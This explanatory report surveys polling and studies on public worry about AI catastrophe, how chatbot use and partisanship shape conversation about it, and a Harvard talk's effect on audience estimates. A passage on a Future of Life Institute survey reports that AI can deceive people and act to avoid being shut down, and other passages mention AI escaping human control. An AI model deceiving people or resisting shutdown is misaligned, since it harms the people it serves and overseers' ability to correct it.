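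Most people also accept the statement without being very worried. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed, but that 68% in their daily lives worried only a little or not at all about AI's effects. A speaker who gets Peter to agree with it may have changed very little.

Some people who disagree with the statement object to its ranking of AI. When Rethink Priorities asked people for their reasons in a follow-up survey, common answers were that other problems mattered more and that AI was not yet a threat. Only 8.8% said that people would keep AI under control, and 5% said that it was incapable of causing harm. Because the statement puts AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, it can lead people to weigh these dangers against each other, just as a comparison with climate change can.

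*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that communication about existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. The paper is about campaigns, whereas a friend can at least explain why the subject matters to someone the listener knows. Still, it suggests that Anna should not expect the statement alone to lead to action.

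A named scientist may be easier to remember than a statement. Anna could say that Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and helped to invent modern AI, sees a 10 to 20% chance of disaster. She needs no survey to say this, and Peter could repeat it. But he could also reply that LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, sees almost no danger. Unless Peter has some idea of how other experts are divided, he has little reason to prefer one famous scientist's view to another's.

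Many Americans also distrust the leaders of AI companies. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in them, 29% said "not so much", and only 24% had some or a lot. A listener who distrusts a company may dismiss its warning as advertising, or may think its products must be dangerous if even its leaders are worried. A warning from a former employee, such as Jacob Coxon, is harder to explain as a sales pitch, though former employees can have their own motives.

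Broad public agreement on safety rules seems to be the closest equivalent to the climate consensus as a figure to repeat. In the same poll, 91% of Americans thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Only 9% opposed that requirement. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

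This agreement could make people more willing to talk. In the climate research, people talked more when they thought friends and family cared, and some may stay silent because they misjudge what others think. If Peter keeps his doubts about AI to himself because he expects to sound foolish, knowing that most people want safety standards too might help him. The agreement isn't evidence that a catastrophe is likely, though, because the public has no special knowledge of AI.

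Of these substitutes, public support is probably the safest for Anna to cite if she wants Peter to talk about AI or back safety rules. If she wants him to believe that AI could kill everyone, she needs to cite the experts and should tell him that they disagree. She might say that Hinton sees at least a one in ten chance, that LeCun sees almost none, and that half the researchers in a large survey gave 5% or more. That is a lot to remember from a conversation. Researchers could test this summary against the 2023 statement and the figure for public support by giving people one of the three at random, then asking a month later what they remembered, how worried they were and whether they had told anyone else.

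## Does everyday chatbot use lead people to talk about catastrophe?

Chatbots give many people a reason to mention AI. In September, for example, Anna could start a conversation by mentioning the chatbot that Peter uses for recipes. Climate change has no equivalent. Campaigners might hope that chatbots will prompt conversations about AI much as hot weather prompts conversations about the climate. But nobody seems to have measured how often people discuss AI, and catastrophe is not among the AI subjects that come up most.

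### Who uses chatbots

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of them used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Pew changed the question between the two surveys, but the old wording counted anyone who had ever tried a chatbot, so the new wording probably did not create the increase. About a quarter of adults used chatbots daily, including 12% who did so several times a day and 4% almost constantly.

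Two other series measure use of AI in general, not just chatbots, so they find fewer people who never use it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) covers personal use during 2025, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers any use in the past month.

| Survey | Subject | Daily or almost daily | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORC, April 2025 | AI in personal life | 14% | 51% |
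| NORC, November 2025 | AI in personal life | 21% | 38% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Chatbots | about 25% | 51% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Any AI, past month | 22% | 16% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Any AI, past month | 16% | 21% |

Chatbot use grew quickly in 2025, but the Annenberg figures fell between spring and summer 2026. Most respondents took part in both waves, so the fall is probably too large to be chance. School and work holidays might explain some of it. Either way, campaigners can't assume that the number of users they could talk to will grow every year.

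Age matters a great deal for family conversations. In the Pew survey, 61% of people aged 30 to 49 used chatbots, compared with 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and over. If relatives were no more alike than strangers, the chance that a daughter in her thirties and a father of 60 both used one would be

0.61 × 0.42 = 0.26

or about one in four. For a father of 70 it would be about one in seven. Relatives probably are more alike than strangers, and only one of them needs to use a chatbot for it to come up. Still, Anna is fairly lucky that Peter has one.

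### How often people talk about AI

There seems to be no published survey of how often people discuss AI with family and friends. Researchers could adapt the Yale researchers' question about global warming by replacing "global warming" with "AI". They could add a second question about how often people discuss whether AI might kill large numbers of people or escape human control.

The closest substitute is a survey of 1,458 US parents of 13- to 17-year-olds, conducted in autumn 2025 and reported in *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). Just over half said they had ever talked with their teenager about chatbots, and roughly four in ten said they had not. Those who had may have done so only once, and a parent who sets rules about homework has not necessarily discussed any wider danger. The result can't be compared with the Yale figures for global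 warming.

Among the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots, but only 51% of the parents thought their teenager did, and about three in ten weren't sure. This suggests that a chatbot can be in regular use at home without anyone discussing it. Chatbot use is therefore a more private cue than the weather. Anna and Peter both feel the heat in their kitchen, but she doesn't know what he types into his phone unless he mentions it.

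Surveys of awareness don't measure whether people talk about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 48% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. Someone who had seen many advertisements could give that answer without ever having discussed AI. In a survey by Talker Research (2026), 54% of 2,000 adults were "getting tired of hearing" about AI. That might make some of them less willing to discuss it, but they may be tired of marketing rather than of hearing about AI from friends.

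Figures on use show how many people could bring up AI from their own experience. They can't show how many do, with whom, or what they talk about. The weather gives a rough idea of how large the difference could be. Everybody experiences weather, yet only about 13% of respondents in the Johns Hopkins survey had talked about the climate in connection with it during the previous month. If chatbots led their users to talk about AI catastrophe equally often, the share of all adults who did so in a month would be

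0.49 × 13% = 6%

This share is a guess. The true share could be lower, because asking a chatbot for a recipe is less related to extinction than a heat wave is to global warming. It could also be higher, because people who have never used a chatbot can still discuss AI.

### Which AI subjects people raise

When Pew Research Center (2026) asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and 1% mentioned work or jobs. The question asked for a type of technology, not a worry, so the last figure doesn't show that people care little about jobs. But the answers suggest that if Anna says "AI", Peter is more likely to think of a chatbot than of a machine that escapes human control.

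An interview project by YouGov gives a better idea of what people raise when they can choose. In April 2026 an AI interviewer asked 1,184 US adults what they would want to tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies, then asked follow-up questions based on their answers. These are some of the subjects that came up:

| Subject | Share of interviews |
|---|---|
| Everyday use | 63% |
| Companies' responsibility and trustworthiness | 32% |
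| Work and the economy | 29% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 21% |
| Long-term existential risk | 20% |
| Regulation and power | 19% |
| Environment and local communities | 12% |

Everyday use came up about three times as often as existential risk. Still, one in five people raised existential risk, which is a lot for a subject as strange as human extinction and not far below the share who raised jobs. Those who raised it mentioned it nearly six times each, in conversations of at most 12 questions, for a total of 1,383 mentions by YouGov's count.

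The 20% is probably too high for ordinary conversation. YouGov's category included AI weapons and shifts in power, which need not amount to catastrophe. The opening question also invited people to address the heads of AI companies, and someone might mention extinction to a chief executive but not to family. The participants had volunteered to chat with an AI, so they don't represent the country. YouGov has not published how many people began with everyday use and later moved on to existential risk, which is the route campaigners have in mind.

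### Why extinction came last in a message test

Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that warnings of extinction can mobilise the public. They also tested which messages about AI would move people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

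Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about children also scored well, and their scores varied least, so the exact wording seemed to matter less. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, though it was fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, so it measures only how messages compare. Suppose all four messages on the screen would persuade Peter to sign a petition. He still has to call one the weakest, and if he always picks the one about extinction, it scores badly even though it would persuade him. The test also had only three messages per theme, so a single unpopular message dragged down the average for mental health. Differently worded warnings about extinction might have done better.

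The messages about weapons are also relevant, because an AI-assisted attack that caused mass death would count as AI catastrophe. They had modest success and worked best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Some catastrophes may therefore be easier to raise than others, particularly with someone of Peter's age.

Trippenbach and colleagues favour campaigning on everyday harms, arguing that public anger about them could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They acknowledge that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots. In their focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Perlstein found that conversations about risks people see as their own responsibility tend towards advice, so if Anna opens with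 jobs, her father may start suggesting retraining courses.

Someone can be concerned about a danger when a pollster mentions it and still find a message about jobs more persuasive. The test, in which extinction came last, is therefore compatible with Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, in which 73% of Americans said they were concerned about a threat to human survival. Most people were probably already worried about something like extinction at the time of the test, since Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls from 2023 and 2025 in which around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI.

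The test took place before the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings of September 2026, so the ranking may have changed, and nobody appears to have repeated the test. It also measured what would make people act, not what they would discuss in everyday conversation. For now, the ranking is a reason to open a petition with concerns about jobs or children. The Quinnipiac result suggests that most listeners would not find talk of extinction absurd.

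Online searches also show more interest in harm from chatbots than in extinction. In the Google Trends data that Trippenbach and colleagues examined, searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more in August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death following conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. People can search for a topic without talking about it, but these results fit the view that chatbots draw attention mainly to the harm they do.

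### How chatbots could help or hinder

The more hopeful argument is that users can see AI's progress for themselves. Peter may remember when his chatbot got the quantities in a stew recipe wrong, and notice that it now plans a week of meals around what is in the fridge. Anna can then ask him what it might do in five years, without citing any experts. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

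But people may not need to use AI to think it is advancing too quickly. In the survey that Gottfried and colleagues report, 61% to 65% of each age group thought so, even though the youngest adults were nearly three times as likely as the oldest to use chatbots. Men and women were about equally likely to use them, yet 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly. If this opinion came mainly from personal experience, it should vary more closely with chatbot use.

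The opposite argument is that daily use makes AI seem ordinary. Perlstein found that people were less ready to discuss an activity the more socially accepted it was, though nobody has tested this for chatbots. Daily users are also more likely to trust AI. According to NORC, 80% of them had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of people who never used it in their personal lives. After getting hundreds of harmless recipes from AI, Peter may find it hard to imagine it as a danger. The recipes are the only evidence he has gathered himself, though they are weak evidence because the systems Anna fears would be far more capable.

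Both arguments could be right, because they concern different steps of a conversation. Chatbots might make it easier for Anna to bring up AI and harder for her to convince her father that it is dangerous. A campaign that counted only conversations would then look more successful than it was.

People can also use AI without knowing what it can do. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, tested 2,000 US adults on which of 16 things AI can already do. Just under half knew that AI can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down. Among high scorers, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Both groups used AI about as much as adults overall, except that low scorers were more likely never to have used it.

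In the same survey, people who used AI daily were among the most likely to support unrestricted development (39%, the same share as among low scorers). Using a chatbot more might therefore not make people more worried unless they also learned about deception and shutdown. But the Future of Life Institute campaigns against unrestricted AI development, and some of the 16 items are facts that worried people are particularly likely to have come across. The score may therefore partly measure worry. If so, it would predict worry even if learning about AI changed nobody's mind.

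### Are users less concerned than non-users?

People who use AI often are more optimistic about it than people who don't. The table gives the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years (Annenberg) or to make society worse over twenty years (NORC).

| Survey | How often people used AI | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Not in the past month | 54% |
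| | Once to a few times | 40% |
| | Many times or almost every day | 29% |
| NORC, November 2025 | Never | 65% |
| | Occasionally | 63% |
| | Weekly | 47% |
| | Daily | 31% |

In the NORC survey, occasional users were about as gloomy as people who had never used AI. Similarly, 47% of light users and 46% of non-users in Annenberg's spring survey expected a negative impact. Frequent use goes with much more optimism, but occasional use seems to go with little.

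These questions were about AI's overall effect, but heavy users were not more relaxed about every specific danger. Among heavy users, 57% expected AI to harm employment, compared with 58% of non-users, and on privacy the figures were 69% and 68%. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a group of keen AI users in five countries who were much more worried than average about AI, especially about their own jobs. None of these surveys compares how worried users and non-users are about extinction, so heavy users may or may not be more relaxed about it.

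### Why the comparison cannot show cause

The gap between users and non-users may exist because people who dislike AI avoid it. In the Pew survey, six in ten people who didn't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, and many also cited worries about privacy and accuracy. NORC thinks trust and use reinforce each other, which is plausible, but its surveys can't measure how much each contributes.

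Other differences between the groups could also produce the gap. In the Pew survey, people with high incomes were more likely than those with low incomes to use chatbots (66% against 41%) and less likely to expect AI to harm society (33% against 40%). Someone with savings and a secure job may be more likely to use AI at work and less afraid of what it will do.

Comparing age groups gives the opposite result. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots (66%) and the most likely to expect a negative effect on society (48%). Among people 65 and over, 23% used chatbots and 35% expected a negative effect, though many in this group were unsure. On its own, this comparison might suggest that chatbots make people pessimistic.

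Changes over time don't settle the matter either. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 51% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2024, and 52% in June 2026. Among adults under 30 the share rose from 39% to 55%. Concern therefore did not fall as chatbots spread, but even if chatbots do reassure people, the expected fall is small. Suppose using AI caused the whole 25-point gap between Annenberg's non-users and heavy users, and that everyone who took up chatbots after 2024 became a heavy user. With 16% more of the population using them, concern would fall by

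0.16 × 25 = 4 points

A few months of bad news could easily hide a change of that size.

The Annenberg researchers have data from 1,241 people who took part in both of their 2026 surveys, so they could check whether those who started using AI more also became less worried. But with only two waves, this analysis would have the same weaknesses as the Yale panel study.

A better test would be an experiment in which researchers offered a random half of a group of non-users a free chatbot subscription and help getting started. After three months, they could ask everyone how worried they were about AI, whether they had discussed it with friends or family, and whether anyone had brought up catastrophe. This would test both arguments about chatbots, but the results would mostly apply to people willing to try one. About seven in ten non-users told Pew they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next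 year, and many of them might turn down the offer.

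## Is AI risk a less partisan subject than climate change?

AI risk is, for now, less partisan than climate change in the United States. Democrats worry more than Republicans about both, but the partisan gap (the percentage-point difference between supporters of opposing parties on the same question) is roughly half as wide on AI, or less. This may change. Since 2023, liberals have become much more worried than conservatives that AI will end humanity, and in September 2026 President Trump called such fears a hoax.

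### Party loyalty in a climate conversation

In the April 2026 survey by the Yale and George Mason researchers, 59% of Americans said global warming was mostly human-caused. In national polls over the past several years, the share of Democrats who worry about global warming has usually been 40 to 60 points higher than the share of Republicans, and the gap on whether people are causing it has been about as large. In a Muhlenberg College survey from late 2025, the parties differed by about 47 points even on whether people had felt its effects.

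A gap this wide affects what people hear, because friends and relatives often vote alike. Suppose that 85% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans worry about the climate, and that three in four of the people anyone talks to share that person's party, while the rest belong to the other. The share of worried people among those a Democrat talks to is then

0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 35 = 72.5%

and among those a Republican talks to it is 47.5%. If talk strengthens existing views, as Perlstein suspects, more conversation could push the parties further apart.

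In the April survey, 57% of Americans called global warming a political issue, so people may also think that mentioning it reveals how they vote. Fear of a political quarrel with relatives may keep some people quiet, though hardly anyone in the Johns Hopkins survey gave politics as a reason for not talking.

Then there is the question of whether a listener accepts the same fact from a friend. Suppose Anna is a Democrat and Peter a Republican. He trusts her, but he knows that nearly all Democrats worry about the climate, so her worry tells him little that he couldn't have guessed from her vote. Say he starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that climate change is a grave danger. He thinks a Democrat would be 95% likely to worry if it were, and 85% likely to worry even if it weren't. When Anna says she is worried, his estimate should become

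(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.85) = 0.22

or 22%. On AI he has less idea what Democrats are supposed to think. If he puts the two chances at 70% and 40%, the same admission from the same daughter takes him from 20% to 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show what Anna would lose if worrying about AI became something that Democrats do. They also suggest that a Republican friend who worried about the climate would impress Peter more than she does.

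### What each party thinks of AI

In Pew Research Center surveys over several years, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In June 2025 the parties were about even, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. But people can be concerned about AI in daily life because of deepfakes or homework, so these answers are weak evidence of what either party thinks about AI catastrophe.

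In a YouGov survey from early 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. That question is closer to AI catastrophe, but it would also cover nuclear weapons.

Pollsters asked much more about AI in September, after the warnings from inside the industry. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans prioritized safety over innovation. A few days later, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that AI's risks were very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

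The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties differed more on other goals. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with countries like China, while Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm (Ortutay and Sanders).

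| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov, early 2026 | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| Safety comes before innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
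| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Have felt the effects of climate change | Muhlenberg College, late 2025 | about 80% | about 33% | about 47 |

Changing the question can shift the partisan gap on AI by 17 points within a fortnight, since the three polls from September 2026 found gaps of 7, 22 and 24 points. The increase from 1 point to 9 and then 24 in the first, second and fourth rows may therefore reflect different questions rather than a growing divide. The 24-point gap also counts only people who answered "very serious". If many Republicans think the risks are somewhat serious, the parties are closer than that figure suggests.

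The size of the partisan gap also depends on which danger people have in mind. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies how people reason, asked about 16 AI concerns and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Politics and the other personal characteristics in its statistical model together explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

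### The same question, three years apart

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* uses repeated polling to track the gap, though it compares liberals with conservatives rather than Democrats with Republicans. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, the shares were 61% and 44%.

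Conservatives went from being 3 points more concerned than liberals to 17 points less concerned. This 20-point change is unlikely to be due to chance. If about 300 liberals and 350 conservatives answered each time, the margin of error would be roughly 8 points on each gap and about 11 on the change between the two gaps.

Liberals' growing concern accounts for nearly all of the increase in the division between liberals and conservatives. Conservatives were about as concerned in 2026 as in 2023. Two polls can't show when liberals became more worried or why. Trump's enthusiasm for AI and his closeness to technology executives may have made liberals more suspicious of it, or they may have paid more attention to the September warnings.

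The nearest climate equivalent is the question about worry over global warming, since both measures count people who are at least "somewhat" worried or concerned. The partisan gap is 17 points for AI and 40 to 60 points for climate. The comparison is inexact because one question is about extinction and the other is about warming of any severity. Americans might also divide less if pollsters asked them whether climate change would end the human race. But all the AI gaps in the table are well below 40 points, and wording alone is unlikely to explain this.

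If we apply the figures on whether AI is developing too fast to the earlier example, with the same mix of friends, 71% of the people a Democrat talks to would agree that it is, as would 60% of those a Republican talks to. The difference is 11 points instead of 25, and most of the people a worried Republican talks to would still agree.

### How the climate became partisan

Americans' views on climate change were once less divided by party. In 1988, the year of Hansen's testimony, the Republican presidential candidate George H. W. Bush promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". As president, he signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992, and the Senate approved it. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, about half of each party thought the effects of global warming had already begun.

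The parties' leaders then moved apart on climate change. Bill Clinton's Democratic administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, which would have required rich countries to cut emissions, and Vice-President Al Gore became the best-known advocate of action. Industry groups and conservative think tanks campaigned against the protocol and questioned the science, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun, compared with a little over four in ten Republicans. But the Republican nominee that year, John McCain, wanted a limit on emissions. Later Republican leaders were more hostile, and Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris climate agreement twice.

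Voters probably took cues from these leaders, but it's hard to say how much of the division the leaders caused. The two parties were growing apart on many other subjects in the same years, and politicians also follow their voters.

Two details of this history matter for AI. The gap widened in the first decade of division mainly because Democrats became more convinced, while Republicans changed much less. Concern about AI has followed the same pattern since 2023, so it is not very reassuring that conservatives have held steady so far. The early dispute was also largely about cost. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the US economy or exempt developing countries, including China, from limits. Senators from both parties could support that resolution without denying that the planet was warming, and the widest division over the science came later.

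### What party leaders told voters in 2026

Trump took a clear position on AI catastrophe in September. Two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

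*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes a series of posts in which Trump called warnings about AI part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking panic, and put fears of AI in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He argued that a slowdown would waste America's lead over China, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also phoned in to a technology conference to assure the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". David Sacks, who advises him on AI, has described the alarm as the work of a well-funded network that includes former Biden administration officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that it was a coordinated operation tied to the election season.

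Trump has made the subject personal, which may be the most damaging part for a conversation. Basu thinks Trump now sees the AI boom as his own achievement and the safety warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. If Peter sees it that way too, he could take Anna's fear of AI as an attack on a president he voted for. Climate change had no such opponent in the White House at the start. When Hansen testified, the Republican candidate was promising to act.

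Other leaders were less clear. *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (ABC News, 2026) reports that many Republican candidates disagreed with Trump about technology before the November midterm elections, and that voters were sceptical of AI and of data centres, the large sites that house its computers. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) says that Democrats stressed the urgency of AI but had no unified plan, and that both parties were struggling with the unpopularity of data centres. In the 1990s, by contrast, Democrats had a climate treaty to defend and a vice-president identified with it.

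Data centres could still lead people back to arguing about climate change. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans have grown more concerned over the past year about AI's environmental impact. That gives Anna another way to start a conversation, but Democrats care more about this harm than Republicans do. If she starts with a data centre's emissions, she and her father may soon be talking about fuel taxes again.

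### Reasons to expect division

Trump's posts gave his supporters a short reply to any warning about AI, one they already use about the climate. Fear of AI has also become more common among liberals since 2023, which makes it easier for conservatives to dismiss as partisan.

Fear of falling behind China may divide voters even if they agree about the danger of AI. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters put particular weight on staying ahead. The Senate took a similar position on climate treaties in 1997, when the argument was about what action would cost and whether China would have to act too. Someone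 who thinks a slowdown would be too harmful has a motive to doubt that it is necessary, though nobody has shown that Trump's voters are reasoning this way.

Opinion of AI may also have improved after his posts. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) puts favourable views of AI at 46% in early October, up from 42% a month before, while unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%. Republicans were more favourable than Americans overall, but that may have been true in September as well, and one month's change is weak evidence.

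### Reasons to doubt it

Republican voters had not adopted Trump's view of AI when *Trump and AI* surveyed people on the two days after his posts. Among Republicans, 77% approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. Just 18% disapproved of it, and 42% were not sure, compared with 0% (after rounding) who were unsure about his job performance overall.

Many of them may not have known Trump's position. In the same survey, 42% of Republicans thought that he put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first, and 30% didn't know. A Republican who wants safety and believes that Trump does too sees no disagreement with him. If his position becomes better known, such voters will have to change their minds about AI or accept that they disagree with him. Many Republicans eventually sided with their leaders on climate, but over half of Republicans told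 the AP-NORC pollsters that AI development was too fast, ten days or more after the posts.

Neither party has a settled reputation on AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll that Rothschild reports, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant advantage for Democrats, and Navigator Research found a small one in October. The AP-NORC poll let people choose neither party, and 39% did, while 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

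Distrust also extends beyond the president's opponents. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll summarised in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters thought that neither his administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough, and they wanted new regulation. People who distrust both parties on AI have little reason to adopt either party's position.

The New York Times/Siena figures differ by age, however. Republicans led on AI by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 points among those under 30. A young adult and a parent are therefore more likely to trust different parties on AI than two people of the same age. This could make a conversation like Anna's harder, even if the country as a whole is evenly divided.

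On balance, Republicans and Democrats have begun to disagree about how frightening AI is, but much less about whether somebody should control it. That could change quickly. The polls were taken in the few weeks after Trump's intervention, and the wide gap on climate took about a decade to open. A drop in the share of Republicans who put safety before innovation would be a better early sign of a widening gap on AI than another poll about trust.

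### Outside the United States

There is some evidence of a political difference in Britain too. Perez and Dutta (2025) analysed the British Social Attitudes survey and found that people with right-wing views tended to see more benefit in a range of AI uses. They published this more than a year before Trump's posts, so the posts can't have caused the difference they found. But the finding is about uses such as those a government might adopt, and someone can welcome AI in a hospital and still fear that people will lose control of it.

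Opinion on climate change is also less divided by party in many other countries than in the United States, so speakers in those countries may gain little by moving from climate to AI. AI's apparent advantage is largely limited to the United States, and Anna can use it only until Peter learns what his party thinks. If he does tell her that AI doom is a hoax, she could ask whether he would still want the companies to put safety first. If he said yes, as about three in four Republicans would, she could continue without immediately having to defend the word "catastrophe".

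## What have studies of conversations about AI found?

No published study seems to have tested whether a conversation between friends or relatives makes anyone more worried about AI catastrophe. The closest evidence comes from a public talk, long debates between forecasters, organised discussions among citizens, and surveys of how often people talk about technology. Some of it suggests that talking can make people like AI more.

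### A public talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to an event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Nate Soares, president of MIRI, wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and had collected counterarguments from colleagues and from people in AI safety, then used them to question Soares for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

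The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. They also said how confident they were and whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement.

Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint, so the median could not fall between 50% (for "40–60%") and 70% (for "60–80%"). Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time, and six chose a lower one.

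A split this lopsided is very unlikely to be due to chance. Kestin and Soares calculated that it is 3,734 times more probable if each person who moved had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up than if moving up and moving down were equally likely. The ratio somewhat overstates the evidence, because they took the 29 in 35 from the same data, but the rise is clear.

The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and the share who strongly agreed with the 2023 statement rose from 73% to 85%.

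The less people had heard about the subject before, the more their estimates tended to rise:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The rank correlation between familiarity and change was −0.38. It would be −1 if every step up in familiarity went with a smaller rise and 0 if the two were unrelated, so the tendency is real but loose. The fall among experts comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, and people shaken by the talk might have decided that they had known little beforehand, which could account for part of the pattern.

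### Why the Harvard result may not apply to a family supper

The audience was unusual. People who choose to attend a talk about how everyone may die are probably open to the idea, and this audience's median estimate before the talk was 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Peter might know as little as the 15 newcomers did, but he would not have chosen to attend.

Only about half the room completed both surveys. Forty people answered beforehand but not afterwards, and some of them may have been unimpressed. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would be

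89 × 6.4 ÷ 129 = 4.4 points

There was also no control group of similar people who answered both surveys without hearing the talk. After hearing about the dangers of AI for an hour, people may have felt they were expected to give a higher number, though the survey was anonymous. Nobody has published a later follow-up to show whether the change lasted, and the effect of the human persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues studied had nearly disappeared months later.

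Finally, the speaker and moderator analysed the results themselves. The event was also an expert presentation, and Anna doesn't have Soares's command of the arguments. But her father can interrupt her whenever he likes, and she can come back to the subject next month.

### Debates between people who know the arguments

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes much longer conversations, held as part of a forecasting tournament. Specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated the chances of various threats to humanity, and the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups discussed their reasons for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

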